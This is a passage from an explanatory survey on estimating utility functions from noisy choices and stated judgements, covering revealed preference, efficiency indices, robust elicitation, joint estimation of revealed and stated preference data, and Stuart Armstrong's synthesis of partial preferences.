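until it reaches one. The probabilities now form a consistent matrix without any logarithms, after subtracting one-half from each. If the tenant chooses flat 1 over flat 2 two-thirds of the time and flat 2 over flat 3 three-quarters of the time, this cost implies that flat 1 beats flat 3 in 91.7% of choices, compared with 85.7% under the logit rule. It also allows an option to win every time with a finite lead. An entropy cost does not, because its slope becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero.

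### A cost attached to the gamble

Dong and Mononen's own model has a similar formula but a different meaning. A person values a gamble P at

V(P) = Σ P(x)u(x) − c(P).

Here the probabilities P(x) are part of the gamble, not chosen by the person. The disturbance c(P) depends only on the gamble's probability tree, meaning the number of different prizes and the probability of each. It is zero for a guaranteed prize. If splitting a branch of the tree can only raise c(P), then c(P) acts as a penalty for complexity.

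Suppose someone's utility is the amount of money in euros, and the effort of considering each possible outcome beyond the first lowers a gamble's value by €2. A half chance of €100, and otherwise nothing, is worth 50 − 2 = 48. A quarter chance of €102, a quarter chance of €101, and otherwise nothing, is worth 50.75 − 4 = 46.75. The person therefore prefers the first gamble, even though the second offers the same chance of winning and larger prizes. Dong and Mononen cite field evidence that people buy simple bets with two outcomes even when cheaper and better alternatives are available.

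In this model, such a choice reflects preferences that are complete and transitive and involve no randomness, so it would recur if the question were repeated. An analyst who assumed expected utility would mistake it for an error. To recover u, an analyst can compare gambles with the same probability tree, because their complexity costs are equal and cancel out.

Dong and Mononen derive the model from conditions on preferences, of which two are the most important. First, if two gambles share a branch with the same probability and prize, replacing that prize in both gambles should not change which one the person prefers, provided no other branch has the old or the new prize. Second, if two gambles have the same tree, the person should prefer the one with better prizes. These conditions leave the form of c(P) open, so the model also covers cases where c(P) is negative and the person enjoys the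 suspense.

### Purchases under a budget

Shoppers rarely face the same choice twice, because prices and incomes change, but each purchase gives many comparisons at once. When a shopper buys one basket of goods although another would have cost no more, economists infer that the shopper likes the first basket at least as much as the second. If the second basket would have cost less, they infer a strict preference for the first, since the shopper could have bought the second and had money left for something extra.

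Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey what these inferences can establish. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of them that contains a strict preference. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function to explain all the purchases. It is equivalent to finding a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

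u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t).

Here u_t is the utility of basket t, and λ_t is roughly the utility of an extra euro when basket t was bought. A computer can quickly check whether these inequalities have a solution because they are linear in the unknowns. Any solution also gives a utility function. The utility of a new basket is the lowest value of the right-hand side across all purchases t, with the new basket in place of basket s.

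Suppose a coffee costs €2 and a tea €1 in the first week, and a shopper spends €20 on 8 coffees and 4 teas. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends €20 on 12 coffees and 4 teas. The second basket would have cost €28 in the first week, so only the second week's purchase reveals a preference between the two. Setting both λs to 1, u_1 to 0 and u_2 to 6 satisfies the inequalities. The utility of c coffees and t teas is then the smaller of 2c + t − 20 and c + 2t − 14. The two baskets score 0 and 6, which are the highest scores among the baskets the shopper could afford in their respective weeks.

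Many other utility functions also fit the purchases, since any u_2 from 4 to 8 satisfies the inequalities with the same λs. We also can't conclude from the purchases that the shopper's utility function is concave, because whenever an increasing utility function explains them, a concave one does too. Without the assumption that the shopper prefers more to less, indifference between all baskets would explain any data.

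Now suppose the shopper buys 6 coffees and 7 teas in the second week instead.

| | Cost of 8 coffees and 4 teas | Cost of 6 coffees and 7 teas |
|---|---|---|
| **Week 1** (coffee €2, tea €1) | €20 (bought) | €19 |
| **Week 2** (coffee €1, tea €2) | €16 | €20 (bought) |

In each week the basket the shopper didn't buy was cheaper than the one they bought, so the choices imply that the shopper strictly prefers each basket to the other. The inequalities also fail, because they require u_2 ≤ u_1 − λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 4λ_2. Together these imply that λ_1 + 4λ_2 is zero or less, which is impossible because λ_1 and λ_2 must both be positive.

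### How large is the violation?

In the early 1970s, Afriat proposed measuring such violations by shrinking the shopper's budgets. At efficiency level e, a purchase reveals a preference for one basket over another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The critical cost efficiency index is the highest e below which all violations disappear. The index is 1 if the purchases satisfy GARP.

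In the example, the first week's purchase stops revealing a preference once e falls below 19/20 (0.95), and the second week's does so once e falls below 16/20 (0.80). Removing either preference breaks the cycle, so the index is 0.95. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) notes that the index can be calculated exactly from such cost ratios, although researchers often approximate it by trying different values of e.

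*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) relates the index to wasted money. For any e below the index, there is a well-behaved utility function according to which the shopper could never have saved more than a share 1 − e of the money spent without ending up worse off. This shopper's index of 0.95 therefore means that at most about 5% was wasted. Unlike a consistency ratio of 0.1, this figure can be interpreted without comparison to random answers.

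However, the smallest repair also determines which purchase to disregard. Here it drops the preference from the first week and keeps the one from the second, so the repaired utility function ranks 6 coffees and 7 teas higher. If the shopper was distracted in the second week, the repair has dropped the wrong preference. A high index may also mean only that the budgets offered little chance to be inconsistent. If prices stay the same and only income changes, a shopper who always spends everything can't violate GARP, however carelessly they choose.

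### Choices that fit utility but not expected utility

The efficiency index can fail to detect obvious mistakes when people choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two accounts pays out. A participant has €15 to spend on points, which cost €2 each in account 1 and €1 each in account 2. The participant buys 6 points for account 1 and 3 for account 2, but could have bought 3 for account 1 and 9 for account 2 with the same money. Both purchases pay 3 points on one side of the coin, but the second pays 9 instead of 6 on the other. The efficiency index is still 1, its highest value, because a single purchase can't form a cycle.

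Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure how far such choices are from expected utility. Someone who maximises expected utility and dislikes risk buys points until

(probability 1 × marginal utility 1) / (probability 2 × marginal utility 2) = price 1 / price 2.

Their measure is the smallest e for which the choices fit this rule when one side of the equation may be off by a factor of up to 1 + e in each decision. The factor can represent a person misjudging the odds of the coin, misreading the relative prices, or having utility that shifts at random between the two outcomes. Echenique and colleagues prove that all three interpretations always give the same e, because the factor has the same effect on the equation in each case.

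For the participant above, e is 1. Account 1 costs twice as much, yet the participant bought more points for it. With decreasing marginal utility, this makes sense only if heads seems at least twice as likely as tails. Prices off by a factor of two would explain the choice just as well. Like the model for ratio judgements, this perturbation model has an error that multiplies a ratio, but it measures the largest error the data require instead of a typical one.

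Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to three earlier online experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States. Each participant divided points between two equally likely accounts on 25 different budgets. Five people fitted expected utility exactly, and the researchers calculated e for the other 3,719. The median values of e in the three experiments were 2.73, 2.53 and 2.09. These values mean that, in the decision needing the largest adjustment, the median participant treated a fair coin as if one side had a 76% to 79% chance.

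Many participants with an efficiency index of 1 still made choices that were far from expected utility. The new measure was more sensitive than the efficiency index to people buying more of whichever points were more expensive. It was also lower on average for people who were younger, had higher cognitive ability or were employed. These patterns suggest that the measure reflects real differences in the quality of decisions.

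But the measure depends on the worst of 25 decisions. In one of the American samples, 172 people had the same e, 3.59. It came from a single budget where points in one account cost 4.6 times as much as in the other. Buying more of the expensive points on that budget would produce this value, whatever the person did on the other 24. Echenique and colleagues therefore also suggest recalculating e without the one or two most extreme decisions. The method assumes that people are risk-averse, which seems reasonable for these data, since about three-quarters of participants never put everything into one account.

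### Keeping every utility function that fits well enough

An analyst can keep every utility function that agrees with the person's answers, instead of choosing one, and recommend the option whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for decisions with several attributes. Each question offers a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. The worst outcome's utility is set to 0 and the best outcome's to 1, so the lottery's expected utility is p, and the answer shows whether the certain outcome's utility is above or below p. Setting p to the midpoint of the values still possible halves their range with each answer.

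One test of the method used a simulated health official who divides a budget among eight projects. The best achievable expected utility was 0.339. The method guaranteed 0.312 after 23 questions and 0.335 after 223. The extra 200 questions improved the guarantee but didn't change the decision, which was to give the whole budget to one particular project.

One contradiction can leave no utility function in the set. Suppose the tenant's best option is flat 1, with a utility of 1, and the worst is flat 3, with a utility of 0. The tenant prefers a 75% chance of flat 1 to flat 2, but also prefers flat 2 to an 80% chance of flat 1. The utility of flat 2 would have to be at most 0.75 and at least 0.80.

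Wu and colleagues deal with this by allowing a limited amount of error. In one version, which suits a person who is slightly imprecise throughout, a utility function may contradict some answers as long as the shortfalls in expected utility add up to no more than Γ. The smallest Γ that works for the tenant is 0.05, which allows any utility for flat 2 from 0.75 to 0.80. Raising Γ to 0.10 widens the range to 0.70–0.85. The other version, which suits someone who occasionally misreads a question, limits the share of answers that may be wrong but not how wrong they may be. If one of the tenant's three answers may be wrong, flat 2 has a utility either from 0.50 to 0.75 or from 0.80 to 1. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) describes a third possibility, in which the person misperceives the outcomes themselves by a limited amount.

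The recommendation can depend on the size of the budget. Suppose the tenant can have flat 2 for certain or a 72% chance of flat 1. With a budget of 0.05, flat 2 has a utility of at least 0.75, so the tenant should take it. With a budget of 0.10, its guaranteed utility falls to 0.70, so the tenant should take the gamble. Wu and colleagues found in their simulations that the guaranteed value falls as the budget grows. The method does not determine how large the budget should be.

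The worst case also depends on which outcomes the analyst uses to fix the scale. The gamble seems safe in this example only because flats 1 and 3 have fixed utilities, which leaves all the uncertainty with flat 2. If the analyst instead gives flat 2 a utility of 1 and keeps flat 3 at 0, the same set of preferences, with the budget of 0.10, puts flat 1 between 1.18 and 1.43. The gamble then guarantees only 0.85, which is less than flat 2's utility of 1, so the advice is to choose flat 2. The zero and unit of a utility function are supposed to be arbitrary, but here changing the unit reverses the advice. When this happens, it seems better to tell the tenant that the answers do not determine which option is better and ask another question.

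An error budget can also hide a mistaken theory. If people give probabilities more or less weight than their stated values, there may be no utility function that fits their answers under expected utility, even if every answer was accurate. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) therefore keep sets of probability weightings as well as sets of utility functions, and choose questions that narrow down both.

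Chen and Liu estimate the size of the errors from the answers, so they don't need to choose a budget. They add Gumbel noise to the expected utility of each gamble and look for the utility function and noise level that make the person's choices most likely. The utility function must increase with money, never get steeper, and stay within a slope limit. There is always a best-fitting function made of straight lines between the amounts that appear in the questions, so it is easy to compute. Repeating similar questions may not help, but if the questions are varied enough, the part of the estimation error that comes from noisy answers shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

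Their simulations are a severe test of the method. Utilities run from 0 to 1 but σ is 10, so the simulated person chooses the best gamble over the worst only 52.5% of the time, far below the 75–85% consistency they cite for real people. In their sample of five answers, the simulated person turns down a 30% chance of $42,500 combined with a 40% chance of $50,200 in favor of a 45% chance of $3,800. Simulations with less noise would better show how many questions a real investor would have to answer.

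Chen and Liu also consider a set of utility functions. Several functions can be equally likely, because the answers give no information about amounts between those in the questions. The straight-line function is the lowest of these everywhere, so the investment that maximises it also has the best worst case. They conclude that the recommendation is robust to both response error and estimation error. But the allowance for response error subtracts the same constant from every investment, so it cannot change the recommendation. The set also leaves out functions that are only slightly less likely than the best one, and these account for most of the estimation error. For example, when the tenant chose flat 1 over flat 2 in 40 of 60 choices, the most likely odds were 2, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.4. A set meant to protect against estimation error should include that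 whole range.

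## How can choices and stated judgements be combined in one utility function?

The tenant's stated ratios and repeated choices each yield a set of utilities, but in different units. Utilities from ratios are on a logarithmic scale that depends on what the tenant means by "twice as good", while utilities from choices are measured relative to the noise in those choices. To combine them, an analyst has to convert one set into the units of the other and decide how much weight to give each.

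Transport planners developed the standard method because neither kind of data was good enough alone. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, point out that records of actual journeys contain no information about services that do not exist yet. Travel time and cost also tend to vary together, which makes it hard to tell how much each matters. A survey can vary time and cost separately and include hypothetical services, but people may not do what they say they would.

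Choices and stated judgements may share the same utilities even if their errors differ in size, and a scale factor can allow for that difference. Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2016) credit this key idea for combining the two sources to Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa in 1990 and to Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere in 1993.

### Shared utilities with separate scales

Suppose travellers choose between a train, a bus and a car. Joint estimation uses a random utility model and writes the fixed part of option i's utility as

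V_i = βx_i + αw_i for actual choices,

V_i = βx_i + γz_i for survey choices.

The attributes in x_i, such as time and cost, appear in both sources, and both sources share their coefficients β. The remaining terms belong to one source only. They include a constant for each mode of travel, so the model can allow for people who favour the train more in a survey than at the station. With Gumbel errors, the choice probabilities are

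P(i) = e^(V_i) / Σ e^(V_j) for actual choices,

P(i) = e^(μV_i) / Σ e^(μV_j) for survey choices.

The scale factor μ is the standard deviation of the errors in actual choices divided by that of the errors in survey choices, so it is below 1 if the survey is noisier. The analyst finds the values of α, β, γ and μ that maximize the sum of the log probabilities of all observed choices from both sources.

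A survey alone could not provide μ, because it gives only the product of μ and β. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) explains that two sources together give the ratio of their scales. If every shared coefficient is half as large in the survey as in the market, μ is 0.5. The method needs at least two shared coefficients, because with only one, a suitable μ would make any two sources agree.

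Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese railway that ran 26 trains a day on one route, four of them with high-grade carriages. Those four cost no more than the others and were always full. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car passengers it would gain by upgrading more trains. The researchers could not estimate this from data on actual journeys, so they asked bus and car passengers which mode they would prefer if 13 high-grade trains ran each day.

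The estimated μ was 1.33, which is not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers were about as noisy as the actual choices. For forecasts, Morikawa and colleagues used the model of actual choices and took only the coefficient for high-grade trains from the survey. The model predicted that rail's share of trips would rise from 73.5% to 77.4%. The constants for each mode guarantee that the model reproduces the current shares almost exactly, so this match is not evidence for the shared coefficients.

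Actual choices implied that business travellers valued an hour saved on the main part of the journey at about 1,500 yen, while survey choices implied 400 yen. The joint estimate was 560 yen, closer to the survey figure, although nobody had decided to give the survey more weight. Adding the log-likelihoods gives more influence to whichever source estimates a coefficient more precisely, which may not be the source the analyst trusts more.

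Ordinary software for choice models cannot estimate μ along with the other parameters, so the researchers also describe a stepwise method. The analyst estimates utilities from the survey alone, then enters them as a single variable in the model of actual choices. The coefficient on that variable is an estimate of 1/μ. The analyst can then rescale the survey data and estimate the other parameters together.

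### Combining two comparison matrices

The same approach works for the tenant's comparison matrices. Suppose the tenant gives the usual stated ratios of 2, 3 and 4, but the choices are less decisive than before. In 60 choices per pair, the tenant takes flat 1 over flat 2 in 60% of cases, flat 2 over flat 3 in 60%, and flat 1 over flat 3 in 70%. The odds are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.33. Applying least squares to each matrix in log form gives two sets of utility gaps:

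| Flats compared | Log of stated ratio | Fitted gap, statements | Log odds of choices | Fitted gap, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Let k be the number that converts stated utilities into the units of the choices, like 1/μ in the railway method. If d_ij is the fitted gap from the statements and y_ij is the log odds from the choices, the k that minimises the squared differences between y_ij and k × d_ij is

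k = Σ y_ij d_ij / Σ d_ij² = 1.906/3.554 = 0.54.

This number does not show how noisy the tenant's choices are, because it would be the same for a tenant whose choices were half as noisy but who squared every ratio, answering 4, 9 and 16. The analyst can convert between the two sources without knowing which explanation is right.

To combine the sources, the analyst looks for one set of utilities u that fits both matrices. With x_ij as the log of the stated ratio, weighted least squares minimises the sum over all pairs of

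W_S (x_ij − u_i + u_j)² + W_C (y_ij − k(u_i − u_j))².

W_S and W_C are the weights on statements and choices. For a given k, each combined gap is a weighted average of the stated gap and the choice gap divided by k, with weights proportional to W_S and k²W_C. Holding k at its value of 0.536 gives these ratios between the flats:

| Share of weight on statements | Flat 1 to flat 2 | Flat 2 to flat 3 | Flat 1 to flat 3 |
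|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.75 | 2.62 | 4.58 |
| 82% | 1.82 | 2.54 | 4.61 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 2.39 | 4.66 |
| 32% | 2.03 | 2.31 | 4.69 |
| 0% | 2.18 | 2.18 | 4.75 |

Estimating k together with the utilities changes little, since k stays between 0.536 and 0.549 whatever the weights.

The sources agree about the distance from flat 1 to flat 3, largely because of the conversion, but they disagree about where flat 2 lies between them. The weight given to each source can therefore change a decision. Suppose a new kitchen would make flat 2 better by a factor of 1.9. The tenant should then take flat 2 with the new kitchen if statements get 82% of the weight, but flat 1 if statements and choices are weighted equally.

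If the two sources have independent errors and no other flaws, it is best to weight each by the reciprocal of its error variance. The tenant's stated ratios have an estimated error variance of 0.055. With 60 choices per pair, the log odds have a variance of about 0.073, which becomes 0.25 after conversion to stated units. The statements then get 82% of the weight, which falls to 32% with 600 choices per pair and the same shares.

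These percentages are less precise than they look, because 0.055 comes from a single discrepancy. If the tenant's typical error factor were 1.5, the upper end of Dijkstra's guess, statements would get 61% of the weight instead of 82%. Flat 1 would then be about 1.9 times as good as flat 2, and the decision about the kitchen would be too close to call.

Skipping the conversion would be worse than choosing poor weights. A plain average of the two sets of gaps makes flat 1 3.25 times as good as flat 3, whereas the tenant said 4 and the fitted ratio is above 4.5 whichever source the analyst favours. If 3.25 were used as the odds of choosing flat 1 over flat 3, the predicted share for flat 1 would be 76%, but the observed share is 70%.

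### Testing whether the sources agree

Joint estimation assumes that the shared coefficients are the same in both sources except for scale. To check this quickly, the analyst can plot the coefficients from one source against those from the other. If the assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line through the origin, and the slope is the ratio of the scales. The plot should exclude the constants for each option, since they absorb the effects of whatever each source omits and need not match.

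For a formal test, the analyst estimates each source separately, then both together, and calculates

2 × (log-likelihood of source 1 + log-likelihood of source 2 − joint log-likelihood).

With K shared coefficients, the joint model has K − 1 fewer parameters, because it drops one set of K coefficients but adds a scale factor. If the sources share coefficients, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples.

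Three flats have two independent utility gaps, so the tenant's test has one degree of freedom and rejects at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84. With the variances above, the least-squares version of the statistic is 0.27. The two sources are therefore compatible by this test, but the test had little chance of rejecting. Even if the analyst observed unlimited choices with the same shares, the statistic would rise only to 1.5, because the stated ratios are so imprecise.

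Hensher and colleagues report more than a dozen tests on different kinds of data, with few serious rejections. They conclude that many published differences between data sources probably reflect only different amounts of noise. In Morikawa's Dutch study of rail and car travel, for example, the coefficients passed the test with a scale factor of 0.27. The standard deviation of the errors was therefore almost four times as large in stated answers as in actual choices. Hensher and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as the ratio of the variances, which is about 14.

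The Japanese railway data fail the test. The log-likelihoods that Morikawa and colleagues published give a statistic of 14.3 with three degrees of freedom, well above the 5% critical value of 7.8. Passengers seem to have traded time against money differently in the survey than in their actual choices. If so, the joint estimate of 560 yen an hour is a compromise between two different values of time. However, the test may reject too easily, because it treats the 434 survey choices as independent when they came from at most 114 people.

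This problem is common because most surveys ask each person several questions. *Combining RP and SP data* criticises a popular shortcut for estimating scale factors on the same grounds. Using a single scale factor for each source is also a simplification. *Combining Sources of Preference Data* applies models that relax the assumption of constant error variance.

The test also cannot show which source is wrong. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity*, simulated buyers whose true preferences they knew. In some simulations, price rose with an attribute that buyers could see but the analyst could not, such as a car's styling. Stylish cars sell well despite their high prices, so buyers seem to care less about price than they really do, and the analyst overestimates what they would pay for other features. The researchers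 also varied whether people valued a feature half as much, just as much or twice as much in the survey as in the market.

The table shows how often the test rejected pooling at the 10% level. In the "many" columns, each simulated purchase was from a different set of products. In the "one" columns, all 1,000 purchases were from the same set.

| Value of feature in survey | Price unrelated to styling, many | Price rises with styling, many | Price unrelated to styling, one | Price rises with styling, one |
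|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| Same | 11% | 100% | 81% | 85% |
| Twice | 100% | 12% | 92% | 80% |

With many sets of products, the test works well as long as price is unrelated to styling. When price rises with styling, the test can mislead. If the survey is accurate, pooling reduces the error in the market estimate, but the test always rejects pooling. The test also always rejects pooling if the survey gives half the feature's true value, even though the two errors partly cancel and the pooled estimate is better than either separate one. If the survey gives double the true value, both estimates are too high by about the same amount, and the test usually accepts a pooled estimate that is just as wrong.

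With a single set of products, the test rejects pooling 81% of the time even when both sources reflect the same preferences. Every buyer responds to the same unobserved styling, so the errors are not independent. Data on one year's car sales have this problem, and collecting more sales from that year does not solve it.

### Averaging reduces noise but not bias

Hypothetical bias is a systematic difference between what people say they would do and what they do. Suppose each stated gap equals the true gap plus a constant bias b and a random error with variance σ². The average of m independent answers has an expected squared error of

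b² + σ²/m.

More answers shrink only the second term. Suppose b is 0.2, which means the tenant overstates flat 1's advantage over flat 2 by a factor of 1.22, and σ is 0.23, as estimated from the tenant's ratios. The typical error is then 0.31 with one answer, 0.21 with ten and 0.20 with a hundred.

Combining the stated answers with choices can give a less accurate estimate than the choices alone. Suppose the analyst has a hundred stated answers, along with 600 choices that give an unbiased estimate of the gap with a variance of 0.025 in stated units. Weighting by the reciprocals of the variances puts 98% of the weight on the statements, because their average seems precise. The combined estimate is then typically off by 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the choices alone. An analyst who knew the size of the bias, b, would add b² to the variance of the statements and give them 38% of the weight,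 which reduces the typical error to 0.12. But the analyst can't estimate b from the variation among the answers, because every answer contains the same bias.

Helveston and colleagues suggest calculating what share of the information about each coefficient comes from the survey. In one of their simulations with 1,000 purchases, raising the number of survey choices from 750 to 3,000 increased this share from 41% to 81% and moved the pooled estimate closer to the survey's. Reporting the share would at least show readers when a result mostly reflects what people said.

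Joint estimation can remove some kinds of bias. The scale factor absorbs an exaggeration that multiplies every utility gap by the same amount, and the separate constants absorb a general tendency to favour trains in surveys. Neither corrects the error when people misstate how much a shared attribute matters to them. A survey that lists prices side by side may make people focus more on price than they would in a shop, but they may focus on it less when no money changes hands. Helveston and colleagues found no agreement in earlier work about which effect is stronger.

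Correcting a bias requires a measurement that does not share it. In an earlier study, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa combined surveys of rail passengers with ticket sales. The surveys had significant errors but recorded who was travelling and why, while the ticket sales gave the total number of trips between each pair of places. Similarly, an analyst who has both statements and choices for some attributes could estimate the bias for those attributes. To apply the correction to a train that does not exist, the analyst would have to assume that the bias is the same for that train.

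### Using biased statements to tell people apart

An analyst can also use statements without assuming that they measure the same utilities as choices. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses statements to distinguish between people who differ in ways the analyst cannot observe. For example, one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays, and another reports 90% if the wage is high and 10% otherwise. Both may exaggerate their willingness to work, but their answers still show that they respond differently to wages.

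The method addresses a problem with choices. People in poor health are more likely to stop working, but those who fall ill may have been less attached to work beforehand. Let X be a person's health, D their decision to stop working or not, and η the unobserved traits that affect both. Before deciding, each person states a set of probabilities P, one for each hypothetical state of health. The model makes three main assumptions:

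1. Among people with the same η, health is unrelated to what they would decide in any given state of health.
2. People with different η give different sets of answers.
3. Every set of answers that occurs in the population also occurs among people in each state of health.

Comparing people with the same answers then amounts to comparing people with the same η. The share who would stop working if everyone had health x is

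μ(x) = the average over all P of the share who stop working among people with health x and answers P.

Here μ(x) is a probability, not a scale factor. Suppose a fifth of workers fall ill. Beforehand, half of all workers had said they would have a 10% chance of stopping work if ill, and the other half had said 40%. Among those who fall ill, a quarter had said 10%, and 20% of them stop working. The other three-quarters had said 40%, and 50% of them stop. Overall, 42.5% of the ill stop working, but people who said 40% are overrepresented among the ill. Weighting the two rates by each answer's share of the whole workforce corrects for this and gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%. The calculation uses the stated 10% and 40% only to group workers, so they don't need to be accurate.

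This requires matched data, meaning statements and decisions from the same people. Often one survey records statements and another records decisions. The analyst then knows that 42.5% of the ill stop working and that a quarter of the ill said 10%, but not how many of those who said 10% stopped. If all of them stopped, μ for illness would be 62%, and if none did, it would be 28%. The range from 28% to 62% is wide, but without any statements it would be 8.5% to 88.5%. If we assume that people who said 40% are at least as likely to stop as those who said 10%, the upper limit falls to 42.5%.

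Méango and colleagues applied the matched method to Americans aged 50 to 65 who were working or looking for work in 2016. Respondents reported their chances of working in two years' time if they were in good health and if they were in poor health. The survey also recorded their actual health and work in 2018.

| Estimate | Out of work in good health | Out of work in poor health | Effect of poor health |
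|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 15.2% | 31.0% | 15.8 points |
| Statements | 14.3% | 38.5% | 24.2 points |
| Decisions, comparing people with similar statements | 17.6% | 31.3% | 13.8 points |

Taking the statements literally overestimates the effect of poor health by about ten points. The combined estimate is close to the one from actual decisions, but its 95% confidence interval, from about 6 to 22 points, is too wide to tell whether accounting for unobserved differences matters. The result also depends on the assumption that being out of work does not change how people describe their health.

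The second assumption is hard to meet. At least half the respondents said they were 100% certain to be working if in good health, so the method has to rely on their answers about poor health to distinguish between them. Méango and colleagues show that if people give ranges or round their answers, even matched data usually narrow the range for μ(x) very little unless the analyst adds assumptions. The assumption also fails if a sense of obligation leads people who dislike work to give the same answers as people who enjoy it.

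The method allows almost any bias in the statements, but its result is less detailed than that of joint estimation. It gives the share of a population that would make a choice under given conditions, but not one person's utilities, and it cannot predict responses to a state of health or a kind of train that nobody has yet experienced.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong wants to construct a utility function for one person, which an AI system could use to act on that person's behalf. Armstrong argues that behaviour alone can never establish what someone prefers, because different combinations of preferences and mistakes explain the same behaviour. Joint estimation avoids this difficulty by assuming that people choose the option with the highest utility, apart from random error. Armstrong instead starts from partial preferences, which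 are comparisons a person makes mentally between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.

Each partial preference ranks an outcome H_i above an outcome G_i and has a weight w_i. On its own, it would set the difference between their utilities to w_i. When several partial preferences conflict, Armstrong chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ w_i (U(H_i) − U(G_i) − w_i)².

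Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a weight of 1. The first two preferences together imply a difference of 2 between A and C, but the third implies a difference of 1. Minimising the sum of squared errors gives A, B and C utilities of 2/3, 0 and −2/3, so A and C differ by 4/3.

This is the geometric mean method in log form. The three weights are the logarithms of entries in a comparison matrix, and each utility is the average of its row. A's utility is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. As with the tenant, the method moves each answer by a third of the discrepancy. Armstrong had previously added up a separate utility function for each preference. Oddly, adding the preference for A over C then increased the difference between their utilities from 1 to 2, although the other two preferences already implied that A was better.

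When the weights differ, Armstrong's method becomes weighted least squares, with w_i as both the size of the desired difference and the importance of achieving it. In one example, a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into separate bins. It prefers a red cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with a weight of 12 each. The desired difference between the bins is therefore 20 when they are compared directly and 24 when they are compared through the floor. The weighted fit gives 20.9, while unweighted least squares would give 21.3.

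Armstrong accepts that size and importance could differ in other agents but thinks they generally coincide in humans. This is doubtful, because someone may be certain that one flat is slightly better than another but have only a vague impression that a third is far worse. A perturbation model would give the first judgement more weight because it is more precise, whereas Armstrong's formula gives it less because the difference is small.

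Indifference is the extreme case. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, each with a weight of 1, but is sure that A and C are equally good. The last judgement has a weight of zero, so it has no effect, and the difference in utility between A and C is 2. Ordinary least squares would give 2/3. Using separate numbers for the size of a preference and the importance of the judgement would solve the problem, but someone would have to supply the importance.

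Armstrong also uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. The robot would rather care only about what ends up in the bins, strongly enough to remove its preferences about the conveyor belt. Armstrong suggests that preferences could count for less if their weights vary a lot with the phrasing of a question, which is closer to weighting by precision. But where the person has no view about how to combine their preferences, the designer's default settings determine how they are combined. In joint estimation, the weights depend on the amount and precision of the data. That can favour a biased source, but other researchers can at least recalculate the weights.

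Another arbitrary choice is needed when no chain of comparisons links two groups of options. Armstrong gives each group the same average utility. Suppose someone has compared two flats, finding a utility difference of 1, and has separately compared some cars. Armstrong's rule places the better flat 0.5 above the average car. If the person then considers a third flat that is 5 worse than the worse of the first two, the better flat rises to 2.33 above the average car, although nobody has compared a flat with a car. Armstrong justifies the rule on the grounds that there is no information to distinguish the groups, but that is a better reason to leave the comparison open than to fill it in.

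Critics have also questioned whether a utility function is the right thing to produce. One noted that wanting a robot to accept correction is a preference about how the robot makes decisions, which is awkward to express as a utility for states of the world. Another pointed out that people may value conscious experiences that feel good without being able to say which physical systems have them. Such a preference does not yet rank all possible worlds, and least squares cannot extend it to cases the person does not know how to judge. Armstrong agreed that current machine learning could not extend it that way either, but he thought the terms had to be defined before the preferences were combined.

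A third critic argued that people have no "actual preferences" apart from some model of them, so once a designer has chosen the model and the procedure, there is nothing to check the result against. A railway can compare a forecast with the number of passengers who turn up, but the nearest equivalent for a synthesised utility function is to ask whether the person accepts it. Armstrong expects that people would often reject a machine's account of what they want, even a good one.

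## Can a cycle of preferences be more than an error?

When the tenant prefers flat 1 to flat 2 by a factor of two, flat 2 to flat 3 by three, and flat 3 to flat 1 by five, the geometric mean method puts flat 3 first, even though the tenant judged flat 2 three times as good as flat 3. Before using the weights, the analyst needs to know how much of the tenant's opinion they capture, and whether the rest is a mistake or part of what the tenant wants.

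### Splitting the answers into a ranking and a cycle

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, separate the two using the Hodge decomposition, a result from geometry. They write the log of each answer as a difference between utilities plus a remainder. They fit the utilities by least squares, so for a complete table the utilities agree with the geometric mean method. The decomposition adds a description of the remainder.

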